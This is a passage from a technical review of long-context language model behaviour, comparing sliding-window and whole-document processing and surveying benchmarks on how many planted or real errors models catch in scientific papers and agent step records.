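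The assumption that attention spreads evenly is the weaker one, because trained attention heads pick out particular tokens. A model could also learn to copy an important fact forward from window to window, but experiments are needed to tell whether models do this.

### What survives after the text has left the window

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested this on five models. They fed each model a text one token at a time and kept its keys and values for only the latest 512 tokens. This amounts to sliding-window attention in every layer, whatever the model's original design. The text contained a secret code, followed by filler about trees, weather and furniture, and ended with a question about the code. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right code a higher probability than each of three alternatives, so guessing would score 25%.

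In the control, the models received only the last 512 tokens, processed from scratch like the last window in a windowed pipeline. This allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of sliding window. When the code had just dropped out of those 512 tokens, the models averaged 24.4% in the control, no better than guessing. With the stored keys and values, all five models scored 100%, but this was an easy case because the code's own stored state was still available for one last step.

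The models' results diverged as soon as that state was gone. Each figure in the table is the percent accuracy over 100 trials. "Short" and "long" refer to the length of the phrase that introduced the code.

| Model | Short phrase, code just gone | Long phrase, code just gone | Long phrase, 8 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32 | 30 | near 25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47 | 35 | near 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 79 | 56 |
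| Mistral 7B | 97 | 95 | 89 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100 | 98 | 96 |

The Qwen models fell from 100% to 32% and 47% when the code moved one token further away. They evidently kept the code almost entirely in the state of its own token, while Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer had copied it into the states of later tokens.

The test with the long phrase also covered a lost definition, the first case in the table of lost context. When the code was the first token of the last window and the phrase introducing it had just been cut off, the control scored 40.2% on average. The models with stored states scored 95.8%, because they had processed the code while its introduction was still available to them. Splitting a text into separate calls loses this kind of information, even when the passage itself is inside the window.

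In a harder version, an instruction early in the text specified which marker the secret code would follow, and the marker and code came 32 to 1,024 tokens later. When that gap was at least 512 tokens and the code had also left the window, Muse Glimmer averaged 62.9% and Mistral 7B 39.9%, while the other three models were close to guessing. In the most distant cases the instruction was about 1,800 tokens, or three and a half windows, from the end. Even the best model therefore lost a good part of the information over a distance that is also near the limit in the simplified theory.

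Of the five models, only Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer have designs that include sliding-window attention, which suggests that training with it teaches a model to pass information on. DeLise and Cromelin don't claim this, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else. The task is also artificial, since relaying one conspicuous code is far easier than relaying every figure in a clinical report in case a later page contradicts it.

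### Models that mix local and full attention

Current models that use sliding-window attention put a full-attention layer after every few local ones. The full-attention layers can attend directly to any earlier token, so the model doesn't depend only on information relayed from window to window.

| Model | Local layers | Attention window w | Full-attention layers | Theoretical reach of the local layers alone |
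|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 50 | 1,024 | 10 | 51,150 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 39 | 2,048 | 13 | 79,833 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 60 | 128 | 10 | 7,620 |

The layer counts for Gemma 4 come from Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* reports that the last layer is always a full-attention layer and that the context window is 256,000 tokens, about five times the theoretical reach of the local layers. Hugging Face's *muse glimmer* describes a pattern of three local layers and one full-attention layer, repeated 13 times. The figures for MiMo come from Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series*. The newer MiMo-V2.6 Pro also uses sliding-window attention, according to Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*.

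*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that using five local layers, each with a 128-token window, for every full-attention layer reduces attention computation and storage almost sixfold on long texts. This is nearly the largest reduction the ratio allows, because the full-attention layers, one in six, account for almost all of the remaining computation and storage.

Hybrid models also rely almost entirely on their full-attention layers to use distant text. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained small models in which half of the layers had full attention and half used a method that needs less computation. Limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens made predictions that depended on distant text much worse, while applying the same limit to the other layers made little difference. They also hid a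 sentence in a long text and tested after each layer whether a simple classifier could identify it from the model's internal state. The classifier's accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the model.

In these experiments, larger attention windows delayed the learning of long-range retrieval, which Qiao and colleagues call "Large-Window Laziness". If a local window of 2,048 tokens already contains enough to predict the next word, the full-attention layers get little training in retrieving earlier text. With 128-token windows, they have to learn it sooner. The gap shrank with more training and nearly disappeared by the end. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* also recommends small windows in such models but reports that very small ones hurt performance even on short texts. Developers haven't settled on a size, with Xiaomi using 128 tokens and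 Meta 2,048.

This design does not explain why MiMo-v2-Flash did so badly with maths problems placed among similar problems in the middle of a long input. At 64,000 tokens, the problem was about 32,000 tokens from the end. With w = 128, it would take 252 local layers to bridge that distance, so only the full-attention layers could have carried the information. Those layers could retrieve the problem from that far away, because the model lost nothing when the same problem stood in the middle of ordinary prose. Size and training evidently matter a great deal within the same design. All five models in Google's Gemma 4 family share it, but they score between 19.1% and 66.4% on an eight-needle test at 128,000 tokens, with the largest model scoring highest.

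Checking the 40,000-token report in a single call to one of these models is therefore quite different from checking it with a windowed pipeline, although both involve sliding windows. When Gemma 4 31B receives the whole document, 10 of its 60 layers can compare page 80 directly with page 5, while no layer can do so in the pipeline.

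## When does splitting a text beat reading it whole?

Splitting a text helps when a model handles the full length badly and each window contains everything the model needs to process it. It hurts when the answer depends on passages that are far apart. If the model handles the full length well, the two methods can perform equally well. Xu and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a formula and tested it on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

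### Splitting the loss into three parts

Suppose a pipeline's answer gets a score between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues compare it with the score the pipeline would have got if every window's output had been perfect, and with the score it would have got if the merge step had been perfect too. This gives three factors:

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_merge × ρ_model

| Factor | This score | Divided by this score |
|---|---|---|
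| ρ_task | Perfect window outputs, perfect merge | The correct answer |
| ρ_merge | Perfect window outputs, actual merge | Perfect window outputs, perfect merge |
| ρ_model | Actual window outputs, actual merge | Perfect window outputs, actual merge |

Multiplying the factors cancels the intermediate scores, leaving the actual score divided by the score of the correct answer. A "perfect" output is the best one the program's instructions allow, such as the best possible 200-word summary. If even the best summaries leave out a storeroom temperature that the answer depends on, ρ_task is below 1.

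Defining each loss as L = −ln ρ turns the product into a sum:

L = L_task + L_merge + L_model

For example, factors of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 give losses of 0.05, 0.11 and 0.22, which add up to 0.38 and correspond to a score of 0.68.

The formula is true by definition, so it predicts nothing without assumptions about how the losses grow. Xu and colleagues inferred the three losses from how the scores changed with window size, because nobody has the perfect window outputs needed to measure them directly.

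### Why windows should win eventually

Xu and colleagues also prove that, beyond some length, a windowed pipeline built on a weak model beats a single call to a stronger one. They assume that the strong model's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, and that each window adds at most a fixed amount of loss. The pipeline's loss then grows at most linearly, so the single call's loss eventually exceeds it.

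As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a single call scores e^(−0.01x²) and a pipeline that splits the text scores e^(−0.05x), where x is the length in units of 10,000 tokens. The two score the same at 50,000 tokens. At 40,000 tokens the single call scores higher, 0.85 against 0.82. At 128,000 tokens the pipeline scores higher, 0.53 against 0.19.

The proof doesn't show where the crossing point lies, which is what a user would want to know. Its assumption about the strong model also fits some measured scores better than others. Xu and colleagues asked models to find, for example, the third-largest number in a long list. When the list grew from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 37% to 11%, so its loss multiplied by 2.2, as the assumption requires. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 54% to 33%, and its loss multiplied by only 1.8. When asked to look up a value by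 its key, GPT-4o made no errors at any length. So within the tested range, the strongest model did not show the collapse that the proof relies on.

Error checking shouldn't get worse as the number of windows grows. Processing other pages in separate calls doesn't make a spelling mistake on page 90 harder to find. If a model finds 70% of the local errors in one window, it should find about 70% of them across a hundred windows.

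### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

The experiments used windows of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens on six tasks. A separate model wrote the instructions for the calls on each window and for the call that merged their outputs. The table compares one call on the whole text with windows of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Scores run from 0 to 1, but the measure differs between tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

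| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole | 4,000 | 16,000 | Llama 3.1 70B, whole | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by its key | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
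| Summarise | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Splitting the text into windows helped most with looking up values and finding numbers, and helped little with summaries. On the number task, GPT-4o mini with windows of 4,000 tokens scored 0.55, while GPT-4o reading the whole text in a single call scored 0.33.

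Identifying a masked character was the only task on which models did consistently worse with windows than with the whole script. The model has to work out who is speaking from how the characters talk to one another, and the clues are scattered through the script. Llama's score rose with window size, from 0.04 at 1,000 tokens to 0.17 at 64,000, close to its score on the whole script.

The number task also depends on the entire list, yet it splits well, because the smallest number in the list is the smallest of the windows' smallest numbers. Splitting works when each window can pass on a short note containing everything the merge step needs, and the instructions have to specify the right note. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number, and one window holds 3, 8 and 9 while another holds 5, 7 and 10. If each call returns its own second-smallest number, the merge step receives 8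 and 7, and the correct answer, 5, is lost. If each call returns its two smallest, the merge step can find it. Xu and colleagues found that instructions written with the merge in mind clearly beat simple ones on this task and on the multiple-choice questions.

Xu and colleagues tested an overlap of 1,000 tokens between windows with Llama on four of the tasks, and it did not reliably help. With windows of 16,000 tokens, the score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and the summary score rose from 0.24 to 0.25. With windows of 4,000 tokens, the summary score fell from 0.23 to 0.19. The masked-character task stayed equally hard, as expected when the clues are much more than 1,000 tokens apart. Overlap also repeats material in the input to the merge step, which they suspect can interfere with merging.

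The best window size ranged from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, depending on the model and the task. On the open questions and the summaries, testing each size on five documents was enough to find one that scored within 0.04 of the best.

All these models date from 2024, and newer ones lose much less at this length. GPT-6 Astra made no errors on OpenAI's eight-needle test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, whereas Llama 3.1 70B found the right value only 15% of the time at 128,000. Splitting a text presumably now starts to beat reading it whole only at much greater lengths, at least for simple retrieval.

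### False alarms add up across windows

A model reading one window can miss something or report something that isn't there. How such mistakes affect the final result depends on the merge step. *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes several cases. When a program adds up counts from separate calls, the errors can add up too. When it merges sorted lists, the final error can be as small as the largest error in any one list. When it generates several versions of a piece of code and tests them, it needs only one correct version.

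A program that combines the errors found in each window also combines the false alarms. Suppose a model wrongly flags something in 5% of error-free windows, independently of the others. For an error-free report split into 12 windows, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the program would wrongly flag nearly half of such reports.

False alarms do a different kind of harm when a question has one answer. Suppose the program takes the first answer that any window produces, a common rule. If the right window answers correctly with probability r, every other window gives a wrong answer with probability f, and the right window is equally likely to be any of the n windows, the chance of a correct final answer is

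r × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ) / (n × f)

The table uses n = 12 and r = 90%, and assumes that windows fail independently:

| False alarms per window | Flawless report gets a complaint | Question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 85% |
| 5% | 46% | 69% |
| 10% | 72% | 54% |
| 20% | 93% | 35% |

When a model reads the whole document in one call, it answers the question only once, with the right passage in its input. When the task is to list errors, how the two methods compare depends on what causes false alarms. If the model misreads one sentence in a thousand, it will do so with either method. If it tends to report something whenever it is asked for mistakes, splitting the text into twelve calls will produce about twelve times as many false alarms as one call.

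In the tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, many windows probably produced an answer when they should not have. Nautiyal and colleagues cut each document into windows of 6,000 tokens, about four per document on average. Each question was supposed to have its answer in a single passage, although an article may state the same fact twice. At least two windows produced an answer for 70 of the 100 questions in one set and for 58 in another. In the first set, 64% of the windows produced an answer, when one window in 3.5, or 29%, would have been enough.

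More elaborate merging did not fix this. In the 70 cases with several candidates, taking the first answer was right 40% of the time, while choosing the answer closest in meaning to the question was right 23% of the time. That comparison is nearly useless for short answers such as names or dates, which have little in common with their questions. Nautiyal and colleagues conclude that performance depends mostly on the model being able to return no answer, and that no method they tried reliably improves on taking the first answer.

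Even so, windows and whole documents scored about the same on these questions. Windows scored clearly lower, at 34.6% against 55.1%, only in the test with very small pieces, where splitting the text separated facts the model needed together.

### When the output is as long as the input

Using windows helped far more in a recent test where the model had to write out the whole text. Metzger (2026), in *When Do Agents Help?*, tested Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on Buddhist discourses in Pāli. The model was given the Pāli divided into short segments and an English translation as one continuous text. It had to find the English for each segment and copy it exactly. Metzger counted a segment as correct if the English matched the human editors' version, ignoring punctuation moved across a segment boundary.

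On ten complete discourses of up to about 6,600 words, the model got 71.5% of 1,486 segments right when it read each discourse in a single call. When Metzger cut the same discourses into pieces of about 850 words, the model got 93.4% right. The three longest discourses, with 287 to 357 segments each, accounted for nearly all of the loss. In one of them, the model got only 161 of 329 segments right in a single call. On the other seven, it got about 91% right in a single call.

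A text of 6,600 words is short by current standards, so difficulty reading it is not the most likely explanation. The output, however, had to reproduce the entire translation. For one discourse, the request hit its limit of 65,536 output tokens, and Metzger had to double the limit to get an answer. A small slip can also spoil a long stretch of such output. In one discourse, an alignment was off by one position for 63 segments in a row. Splitting the text into shorter pieces limits the damage.

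The same model did better on whole discourses when it worked as an agent that could make many calls, run code and check its output. It got 84.3% right, and 92.1% after a second model reviewed the result. On the 850-word pieces, all three methods scored between 93.4% and 93.6%. This suggests that much of the single call's loss came from writing everything at once rather than from an inability to use the text.

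The pieces also had two advantages unrelated to length. They left out translator's notes belonging to distant parts of the discourse, and Metzger used the correct answers to decide where to cut the English, so each piece was sure to contain the right passage. A user without the answers would have to find the cuts some other way, and nobody has measured how much that would reduce accuracy. Metzger does not claim to have isolated the effect of length.

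Converting scanned pages into text is another task with a long output. In *Dr.DocBench*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on difficult pages from books, giving them between 1 and 15 consecutive pages per call. One measure was the error in reading order, the sequence in which the model outputs the blocks of text on the pages, scored from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong).

| Model | 1 page per call | 15 pages per call |
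|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Errors in the wording of the text increased less. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text error rose from 0.22 to 0.37, and for Qwen3.5-Plus only from 0.35 to 0.37. Formula transcription did not decline steadily, though GPT-4o broke down on formulas and Claude got worse at 15 pages. Yang and colleagues suggest that formulas hold up because everything a model needs to transcribe one is close together. Going from one page to two slightly reduced the text error for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 0.335 to 0.322, and barely changed it for GPT-5.5. A second page can help where a paragraph runs over a page break. Yang and colleagues chose two pages as the standard setting for their other tests.

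These figures cover only law and medical books that the researchers chose because existing systems handle them badly. A model that skips or cuts short some of the 15 pages would also score worse on reading order, so the length of the output may again be the cause.

In a single example from Yang and colleagues, ByteDance's Doubao transcribed a table correctly when it was on the first page of a two-page window. When the same table was on the second page, the model missed it and returned content from the first page.

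A list of errors is much shorter than the report it refers to, so neither study shows that windows would help a checker as much as they helped these models. The studies apply better to a model asked to return a corrected copy of the whole report.

### Reranking search results

Search systems often ask a language model to rerank a list of results, which means sorting them so that the most relevant come first. A sliding window is a standard way to do this. With 100 results, the program first gives the model results 81 to 100 to sort. It then moves up by 10 and gives the model the results now in places 71 to 90, which include the best ten from the previous window. The ninth call covers the top 20 places, so a relevant result that started in 95th place can reach the top of the list.

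Tian, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared a single call with sliding windows for ranking scientific papers in *LLM-Based Compact Reranking with Document Features for Scientific Retrieval*. They scored the first ten results from 0 to 100, with higher scores for placing relevant papers near the top. On questions about computer science papers, the average score across three models was 26.0 with a single call and 40.8 with sliding windows. The windows used about nine times as many tokens (9.06 million against 1.01 million) because nine calls on 20 papers each processed 180 papers in total, while the single call processed 20.

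However, the two methods processed different amounts of text. The single call covered only the first 20 results, while the sliding windows covered all 100, so the single call could not consider a relevant paper in 60th place. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, the score kept improving as Tian and colleagues put more papers into one call, until the text began to exceed their limit of 32,000 tokens.

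Their own method also suggests that the gain comes from covering more papers. It first sorts 200 papers in one call using short descriptions, such as categories and keywords, then sorts the best 20 using their longer texts. Without sliding windows, it scored 42.2 and used 3.60 million tokens, 40% of what the windows needed. Adding sliding windows raised the score to 43.8 but took 11.65 million tokens.

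Reranking suits sliding windows because the overlap passes the top-ranked papers from each call to the next, which merges the results along the way. In the error-checking pipeline, the overlap only repeats text, and the call on window 9 doesn't receive what the model found in window 8. Reranking also needs little context, since a model can judge a paper's relevance to a question without seeing the other 99.

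### A rule for checking a document

Windows help a checker with local errors, if the model overlooks fewer of them in a short input, but they hide errors whose evidence is spread across windows. Let c be the share of errors that no single window can reveal. Let r_w be the model's recall on local errors when it gets one window at a time, r_d its recall on local errors in a whole-document call, and r_x its recall on the hidden errors in a whole-document call. Ignoring false alarms and losses in the merge step, windows find more errors if

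(1 − c) × (r_w − r_d) > c × r_x

Suppose splitting a text into windows raises recall on local errors from 60% to 70%, and a whole-document call catches 30% of the errors that can't be detected within a single window. Splitting then finds more errors overall as long as fewer than 25% of all errors are of this second kind. If the whole-document call already finds 68% of the local errors, the limit drops to about 6%. The advantage of splitting therefore shrinks as long-context models improve and their recall on long inputs approaches their recall on short ones, even if both are far from perfect.

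The results above fit this pattern. With Llama 3.1 70B at 128,000 tokens, length hurt performance so much that windows did better on most tasks. Length had little effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 with shorter documents, so windows gained nothing, and they did worse when the evidence was split between them. Windows can still work when an answer depends on the whole text if the notes from each window are short and complete, as in finding the smallest number. Splitting can also help when the output is long, even if the model has no trouble using the whole text. None of these tests involved finding an unknown number of unknown errors, so the recall figures in the formula have to come from elsewhere.

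A few medium-sized windows are a compromise between twelve small windows and one large input. If the program cuts the 40,000-token report into windows of 16,000 tokens with an overlap of 500, it needs only three. Two passages 8,000 tokens apart then share a window 52% of the time, whereas windows of 4,000 tokens would always separate them. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per call regardless of window size, the chance of at least one false alarm on a flawless report falls from 46% with twelve windows to 14% with three.

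## How many errors do models miss when they check long texts?

The best models of 2025 and 2026 missed roughly 30% to 60% of the errors that researchers planted in scientific papers. When asked to find one particular mistake in a long record of an AI agent's work, they failed to locate it exactly about two-thirds of the time or more. Much of the variation arises because the tests differ in how hard the errors are to find, how many errors a model may report and what counts as finding one.

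### Checking without a question

Unlike the question in the 20-passage test, an instruction to find mistakes doesn't indicate which passages are relevant. Many errors can also be found only by comparing two sentences. A 100-page report with 2,000 sentences contains almost two million pairs, and only a few of them reveal an error.

A model checking for errors also has to decide when to stop. If it is looking for the answer to a question, it can stop once it finds it, but a model that has found four errors can't tell whether there is a fifth. Each additional error it reports takes more reasoning and risks a false alarm.

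Some errors are omissions, like the promised kidney tests whose results never appear. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested an easier version of this problem in *AbsenceBench*. They gave models a complete text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to program code, and the inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode did best of the 14 models, with an average F1 of 71.2%, but it scored 30.9% on the code changes. They used F1 because a model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole original.

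Models found added lines much more easily than removed ones. When researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored close to 99.5%. When the researchers removed lines instead, the same models scored 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem even without the original for comparison.

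Fu and colleagues suspect that models struggle because attention can't put weight on a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits their explanation, although a placeholder also shows the model where to look. In the poems and number sequences, models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may also do badly at checking a finished report with one or two gaps. A checker also normally has only one version of the text, so it has to infer from the rest that something is missing.

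### How researchers count the errors a model missed

Planting errors gives researchers an exact count, but planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes a psychologist whose test took several attempts because the models found the first set of errors too easily. Researchers can instead collect papers with known errors, such as papers that their authors withdrew. These errors are real, but the list is rarely complete, so if a model finds an unlisted error, it may be counted as a false alarm.

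Researchers also usually rely on another model to judge whether a report describes the listed error. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) let each model report up to five problems per paper in 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from a public archive. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, OpenAI's o3 found the known error in 80.4% of the papers. With o3 itself as judge, the same reports scored 50.2%. In one case, a report described a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the authors' note mentioned an error in equation 13. Gemini called it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. Zhang and Abernethy counted an error as found only when both judges agreed that the report described it, which gave o3 a score of 48.2%.

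Comparing the text a model quotes with the changed passage makes scoring depend less on the judge's opinion. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as found if the model's excerpt matched one of the faulty passages closely enough, word by word, or if a judge model accepted the excerpt. Results under this rule matched the human annotators' judgments in 246 of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

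A model could get perfect recall by listing every sentence in a paper, so Xi and colleagues allowed at most ten excerpts per paper, ranked by importance, and limited their length.

### Planted errors in machine-learning papers

FLAWS contains 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error. The papers come from a 2025 machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 wrote the errors by picking a central claim in each paper and changing the text to undermine it. Five models then searched the altered PDFs for errors. The table shows the share of planted errors that each model found in its first 1, 3, 6 and 10 reports.

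| Model | 1 report | 3 reports | 6 reports | 10 reports | Typical number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 4 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 4 |

In their first three reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek found almost the same number of errors. In their first ten, DeepSeek found nearly twice as many, largely because Gemini usually stopped after four. Part of the apparent difference in skill therefore comes from when the models stop.

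The scores are also low by design, because Xi and colleagues removed the easy errors. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, and only 468, about 5%, passed all the filters. In one filter, the model that had written an error searched for it in the altered paper, knowing that one claim was broken. GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors that reached this stage, and the researchers discarded those. A score of 39.1% therefore measures recall on errors that an earlier search had already missed.

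A different test of the same model gave much higher recall. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker in which one GPT-5 call looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculations, and a second call removes false alarms. They made three altered copies of each of five of their own papers and planted six errors in each copy, for a total of 90. The checker found 60.0% of them, averaged over three runs. The errors included simple typos in formulas and wrong citations, which the FLAWS filters would probably have removed. The 21-point gap between the two tests therefore shows little about GPT-5 itself.

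Recall was highest for errors in mathematics (66.7%), followed by tables and figures (61.9%), explanatory text (55.9%) and cross-references (53.8%). A sentence that points to the wrong table is one example of a cross-reference error. Noticing it requires looking up the table, which may be pages away. But with 90 errors split into four groups, the best and worst groups differ by only a few errors, so the ranking could easily change in another sample.

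To measure precision, the researchers checked 316 problems that the checker reported in 60 other published papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. They chose only papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so precision may differ on ordinary papers. Precision and recall were measured on different papers, so combining them into an F1 score would be misleading.

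### Errors that the authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real errors rather than planted ones. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers from ten fields with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged in a correction, a withdrawal or a reply to critics. The papers average about 12,900 tokens, roughly a third of the 40,000-token report, plus 18 images. A detection counted only if the model gave the right location and a judge model agreed that it had described the same error.

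The best of the ten models tested on SPOT, o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports matched a listed error. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with a recall of 10.1%. The precision figure is probably too low, because Son and colleagues counted every report that wasn't on their list as false. They considered further genuine errors in these papers highly unlikely. Yet the GPT-5 checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per published machine-learning paper, and people confirmed most of those they examined. Many of these mistakes are minor, but a model that correctly reported similar ones in SPOT would have had its precision lowered.

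The share of errors found depended heavily on the type of error. Over four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors at least once, but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images but hardly any of the equation errors.

A single run of o3 caught 18.4% of the errors, and four runs together caught 37.8%. If every error had the same independent 18.4% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have caught about 56%. Some errors were therefore easy for o3 to find repeatedly, while it missed others in all four runs.

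Newer models do better on this material, but the published comparison overstates the gain. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT in a single call. The paper compares this with o3's score of 21.1% on the whole benchmark, including the images on which o3 scored zero. On equations alone, o3's recall must have been well above 21.1%.

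### Tests from 2026

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and, between March and June 2026, ran the papers through two commercial reviewing tools and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many of the errors were made by deleting text, such as a sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The table shows seven of the eleven systems.

| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments per paper | Comments per error caught |
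|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 51 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 70 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 36 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 57 | 31 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 23 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 30 | 13 | 4.2 |

The systems that caught the most errors generally wrote the most comments. GPT-5.5 wrote about 51 comments per paper, seven of which matched a planted error. Litvak did not check how many of the other 44 were false alarms and how many identified flaws already in the original papers. The test was also small, and Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the matches.

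Together, the systems caught 93 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. For each system, the others caught most of the errors it missed. Running the same model three times did not reveal additional errors, unlike in SPOT. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

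Other planted-error tests from 2026 give similar totals for the best systems. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of subtle errors in real papers, while the weakest, which used openly available models, caught fewer than 5% even of blatant ones. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found 91.1% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers by writing and running small programs to check the numbers. Citation errors in the same field were much harder to find. Skepthical, a system that has to retrieve the cited papers, found 46.7%, and no other system found more than 26.7%. The evidence for a citation error is in another document, so even a perfect reading of the paper may not reveal it.

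*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which Litvak also cites, tested review systems on errors planted in papers from eight subject areas. The best system found 71.6% of the errors. A weaker one, called coarse, found only 19.6% of errors in the papers' claims and 26.3% of errors in descriptions of experiments. Some of the systems report only their 5 to 10 most important comments, which lowers their recall, as the limit in FLAWS does.

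### Mistakes in the records of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in steps, and each step typically contains some reasoning, an action such as running a command, and the result. The record of a long task can have hundreds of steps, and people want models to check these records because there are too many for people to read.

The tests differ in what models have to do. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), models label every step as correct, neutral or harmful. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 records and used 1,423 of them to test whether models could find the first mistake, if there was one. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models are told that the run failed and have to find the earliest error responsible for the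 failure.

| Test | Task | Average steps | Best exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | First harmful step | 9 | 65.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, biology data | First mistake | 10 | 63.2% |
| Rahman and colleagues, software | First mistake | 28 | 26.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, command line | First mistake | 33 | 32.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Error behind the failure | 29 | 52.8% |
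| Qi and colleagues, software | Error behind the failure | 120 | 24.4% |
| LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues | Error behind the failure | 156 | 24.1% |

Scores are highest on the shortest records, but they range from 27% to 53% on records of about 30 steps, so length can't be the only factor. Rows with different tasks aren't directly comparable either. For example, Fan and colleagues also counted a record as correct if it had no harmful step and the model reported none.

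A model that must label every step doesn't have to decide when to stop. Under this rule, Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly. The two models that the researchers examined most closely tended to label incorrect steps as correct, so they missed errors.

Rahman and colleagues found that models often came close to the first mistake without identifying the exact step. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 picked the exact step in 21.9% of the failed runs and a step within three of it in 48.7%. They also concluded that detecting whether a run contained any mistake at all was easier, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-5.5 had the best F1 on software tasks, 69.9%, but 306 of the 600 runs had failed, so a program that flagged every run would have scored 67.5%. On command-line tasks the best model scored 88.2%, against 85.7% for flagging every run. Claude Opus 4.6 overlooked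 68% of the failed runs on software tasks.

In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, existing methods found the responsible error in 35% to 50% of short records but in fewer than 15% of long ones. Their own method, TRAJDEBUG, stayed above 20%. Two features of the test make this decline harder to interpret. In a sample of 50 failed records, each contained 7.6 errors on average, and longer records contained more, so a model could notice the responsible error and still name a different one. The baselines that gave the model the record in one call also cut off text beyond a limit, so on the longest records some of the evidence may never have reached the model.

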